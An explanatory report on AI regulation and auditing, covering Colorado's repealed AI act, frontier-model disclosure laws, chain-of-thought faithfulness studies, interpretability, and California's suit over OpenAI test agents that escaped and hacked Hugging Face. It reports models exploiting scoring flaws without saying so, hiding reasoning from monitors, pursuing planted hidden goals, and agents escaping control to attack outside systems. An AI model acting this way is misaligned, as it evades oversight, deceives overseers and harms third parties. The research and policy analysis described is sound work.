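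Suppose a landlord's screening tool had an impact ratio of 0.6 for one group, and the landlord recorded this in its annual assessment but kept using the tool. The landlord would have gained the presumption by completing the assessment, but the assessment would also have shown that it knew of the risk. That makes the assessment more useful than New York's audit, where publishing the same ratio completes the duty. But it would have worked only if the attorney general asked to see it.

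Colorado's act required deployers to tell people before a system helped make an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to explain the main reasons, how much the system had contributed and what data it had used. It also had to let them correct mistakes and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human. Such an appeal is more promising than routine supervision because the applicant can supply facts that the model never had. But applicants could not sue under the act if the deployer ignored them. Only the attorney general could enforce it, so enforcement depended on that office's priorities, just as enforcement of New York's law depends on the city's.

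### Colorado's repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He objected that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. His objection overlooks disparate impact, which has been part of American employment law since *Griggs*. Attempts to amend the act failed in 2025, and the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026.

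In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and suggested that it might force models to produce false results. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Colorado act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer.

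On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad support in both parties (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The new act removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to assess impacts (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The remaining duties are mostly notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

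Colorado's new act applies to tools that process personal data and "materially influence" important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026)). That phrase may cause the same problem as New York's "substantially assist", because a company can argue that its recruiters only glance at the score. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). By the same date, the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying what companies have to disclose (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*).

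Businesses had complained that the 2024 act was vague and expensive to follow, and would make even small companies document ordinary software. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because a company could not tell from "reasonable care" whether an impact ratio of 0.75 was acceptable or which measure of fairness a court would use. Civil rights groups answered that people who lose a job or a flat because of a faulty model rarely find out why, and that companies should look for discrimination before it happens instead of leaving victims to prove it afterwards.

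The legislature could have addressed the first complaint without giving up the second aim by specifying a measure and a threshold for further investigation, as the four-fifths rule does in employment. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the notices will tell some people that software assessed them. But a plaintiff needs figures for whole groups to show a disparate impact, and the new act no longer requires companies to produce them.

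## General-purpose models: disclosure duties for systems their makers only partly understand

The EU and Colorado acts attach most of their duties to a purpose, such as hiring or lending. A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed purpose. The same model may write a poem, rank job applicants and repair software for people its developer doesn't know. Legislators have therefore mostly asked the developers of these general-purpose models to disclose what they built, how they tested it and what went wrong.

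### Why the earlier methods strain

A lender's model produces one score, which Shapley values can divide among the applicant's income and debts. When a recruiter pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot produces several hundred words, and each depends on all the text before it, including the recruiter's phrasing. One could calculate how much every word of a CV affected every word of the answer, but a rejected applicant could not learn from those thousands of numbers why the chatbot left her out.

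Bias audits run into a similar problem. Calculating an impact ratio requires a list of applicants and their outcomes, which the developer doesn't have. An auditor can send the chatbot identical CVs under different names, but the result holds only for that job, that wording of the request and that version of the model.

Responsibility is also spread more widely than it was between SCHUFA and the banks. The developer may not know that anybody uses the model for hiring, the employer cannot inspect the model, and the recruiter wrote the instruction. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties for that use. An employer may well not realise that it has taken on these duties when a recruiter starts pasting CVs into a chatbot.

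### What developers must disclose

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy, document their models for regulators and inform the companies that build on them. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

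California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which its legislature amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, mainly from companies with revenue over $500 million | Much as in California |
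| Public | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much as in California |
| Regulator only | Technical documentation on request; full safety documents and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |
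| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework, including which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The law sets no such limits itself, but it requires each company to follow its own framework. This gives courts a standard they can test, but the company chooses it, so a company that promises little is safer from prosecution than one that promises a lot. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

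Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with little human direction, when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The legislature wrote the clause for disasters, so it did not cover an event that might warn of one.

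### The first enforcement of the EU rules

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order corrections, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

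On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than thirty companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and training data.

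By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, but it was unclear whether the act covered models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The act exempts research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market, which made sense when an untested model could harm only the laboratory. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026).

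### From model cards to system cards

Much of what these laws require companies to publish grew out of a voluntary practice. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document of a page or two stating what a model was for, what data its developer had used, and how accurate it was for different groups, such as older women or people with darker skin. A buyer of a face-recognition program could use the card to see whether it failed more often on some faces.

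That format assumes a model with a known task and a measurable error rate. For general-purpose models, companies moved to longer "system cards", which also describe safeguards and attempts to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4 card, published in May 2025, runs to about 120 pages and covers deception, dangerous knowledge of biology and behaviour in invented workplaces. System cards contain far more about risk than model cards did, but often less about how the developer built the model. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety.

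The developer also chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. A deployer who wants to know whether the model ranks CVs fairly may find nothing about that in the 120 pages.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' disclosures since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the resources behind a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model and its release, and its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public information (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Companies could then contest their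 scores or disclose more.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The large American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks.

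The 17-point fall overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added new companies. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to write a report.

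A company can score highly for disclosure without behaving well. In the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed that they used no human labour to create training data, and this counted as new information. The gaps in disclosure are still informative. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and a model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. A regulator who relies on published test results needs to know the extent of this overlap more than it needs additional results.

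Differences in what companies disclose may partly reflect who their customers are. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. A bank, unlike someone using a free chatbot, can make disclosure a condition of a contract. Legislation may produce disclosure where the market does not, but companies resist it. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

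### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Many newer models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to be what the refused borrower wanted, a plain-language account of how the system reached its result. The account is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a particular answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another put the answer in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether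 the written reasoning mentioned it.

Models also change their answers by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose that, on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to one of the other two options 6 times. That is an average of 3 switches to each of the other options, so chance would also account for about 3 of the 30 switches to the hinted answer, which leaves 27. If the reasoning mentions the hint 6 times, the score is 6/27, or 22 per cent, instead of 6/30, or 20 per cent.

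Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions. The accounts that left out the hints were on average longer than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

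The hints in Anthropic's experiment were easy to use, however, and a model can copy an answer without writing out any reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model has to write down the steps of a task that is too hard to do otherwise, so a monitor reading those steps can catch it. If they are right, written reasoning is decent evidence for a company looking for complicated plans, such as sabotage, but poor evidence of a simple bias, such as one against a job applicant's name. An auditor could test for that bias with Anthropic's design, by changing only the name on the CV, seeing whether the recommendation changes, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions the name.

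Even the evidence about complicated plans is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, developers lose visibility as they improve pretraining, and they are unlikely to stop improving it to help auditors. A law that accepted written reasoning as the required explanation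 would depend on evidence that is disappearing.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. An auditor with such a trace can show that a model's explanation is false, which the explanation alone would not reveal. But the researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only part of the mechanism.

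Whether this can help an audit depends on what the auditor may see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send the model questions and read its answers |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal figures, such as the probability of each possible next word |
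| White-box | Can examine the weights, trace internal calculations and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Gets the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests |

Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model is not enough to establish that it is safe. One reason is that harmful behaviour may be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who tries 10,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce it about a thousand times daily. A model may also have a dangerous ability but decline to use it when asked, and brief retraining can reveal whether the ability is still there. Finally, an auditor who finds a fault from outside can rarely say what caused it, so the developer may fix only the example the auditor found.

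An Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), supports giving auditors more than the ability to query a model. The researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams who did not know the goal tried to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. The experiment tested only one model, with a planted goal, and access to the training data may have helped the teams as much as access to the weights did.

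Companies have serious reasons to refuse auditors white-box access. Anyone who steals the file of weights has the whole model, without spending the billions that went into it and without the developer's safeguards. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and auditors may also work for competitors. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can have white-box access without receiving the file. They can work on the company's premises or send instructions to a secure system that returns only results, under the kind of confidentiality duties that financial auditors already accept. Zero-knowledge proofs could also confirm that the model the auditor tested is the one the company sells.

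The AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model through its ordinary interface or by further technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. California's SB 53 gives nobody a comparable right. It requires large developers to report how far they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

### California's suit against OpenAI

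On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the older legal ideas of unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares. No court has ruled on the claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had since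 published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint directly addresses the responsibility gap, where a developer can plead that nobody foresaw what a learned system would do. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, so an attack of some kind was "entirely foreseeable" even if its details were not.

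The claim about misleading statements is easier to test, because OpenAI's own statements set the standard and its records can show whether it met them. But a company that had promised nothing about its testing would be harder to sue, so a duty such as SB 53's, which requires large developers to publish their practices, is needed to stop them from withholding that information. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but a judge would have to decide, without an agreed standard, how securely a company must isolate experimental agents.

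The two sides also dispute the evidence. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count does not measure how serious the unpublished incidents were. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) centres on this accusation of obstruction. Boone quotes OpenAI as saying it engaged "constructively" with the office.

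California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can instead count each misleading statement to the public. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson this way over its marketing of pelvic implants. The order could matter more than the money, since a judge could require the isolation and monitoring that SB 53 leaves each company to define.
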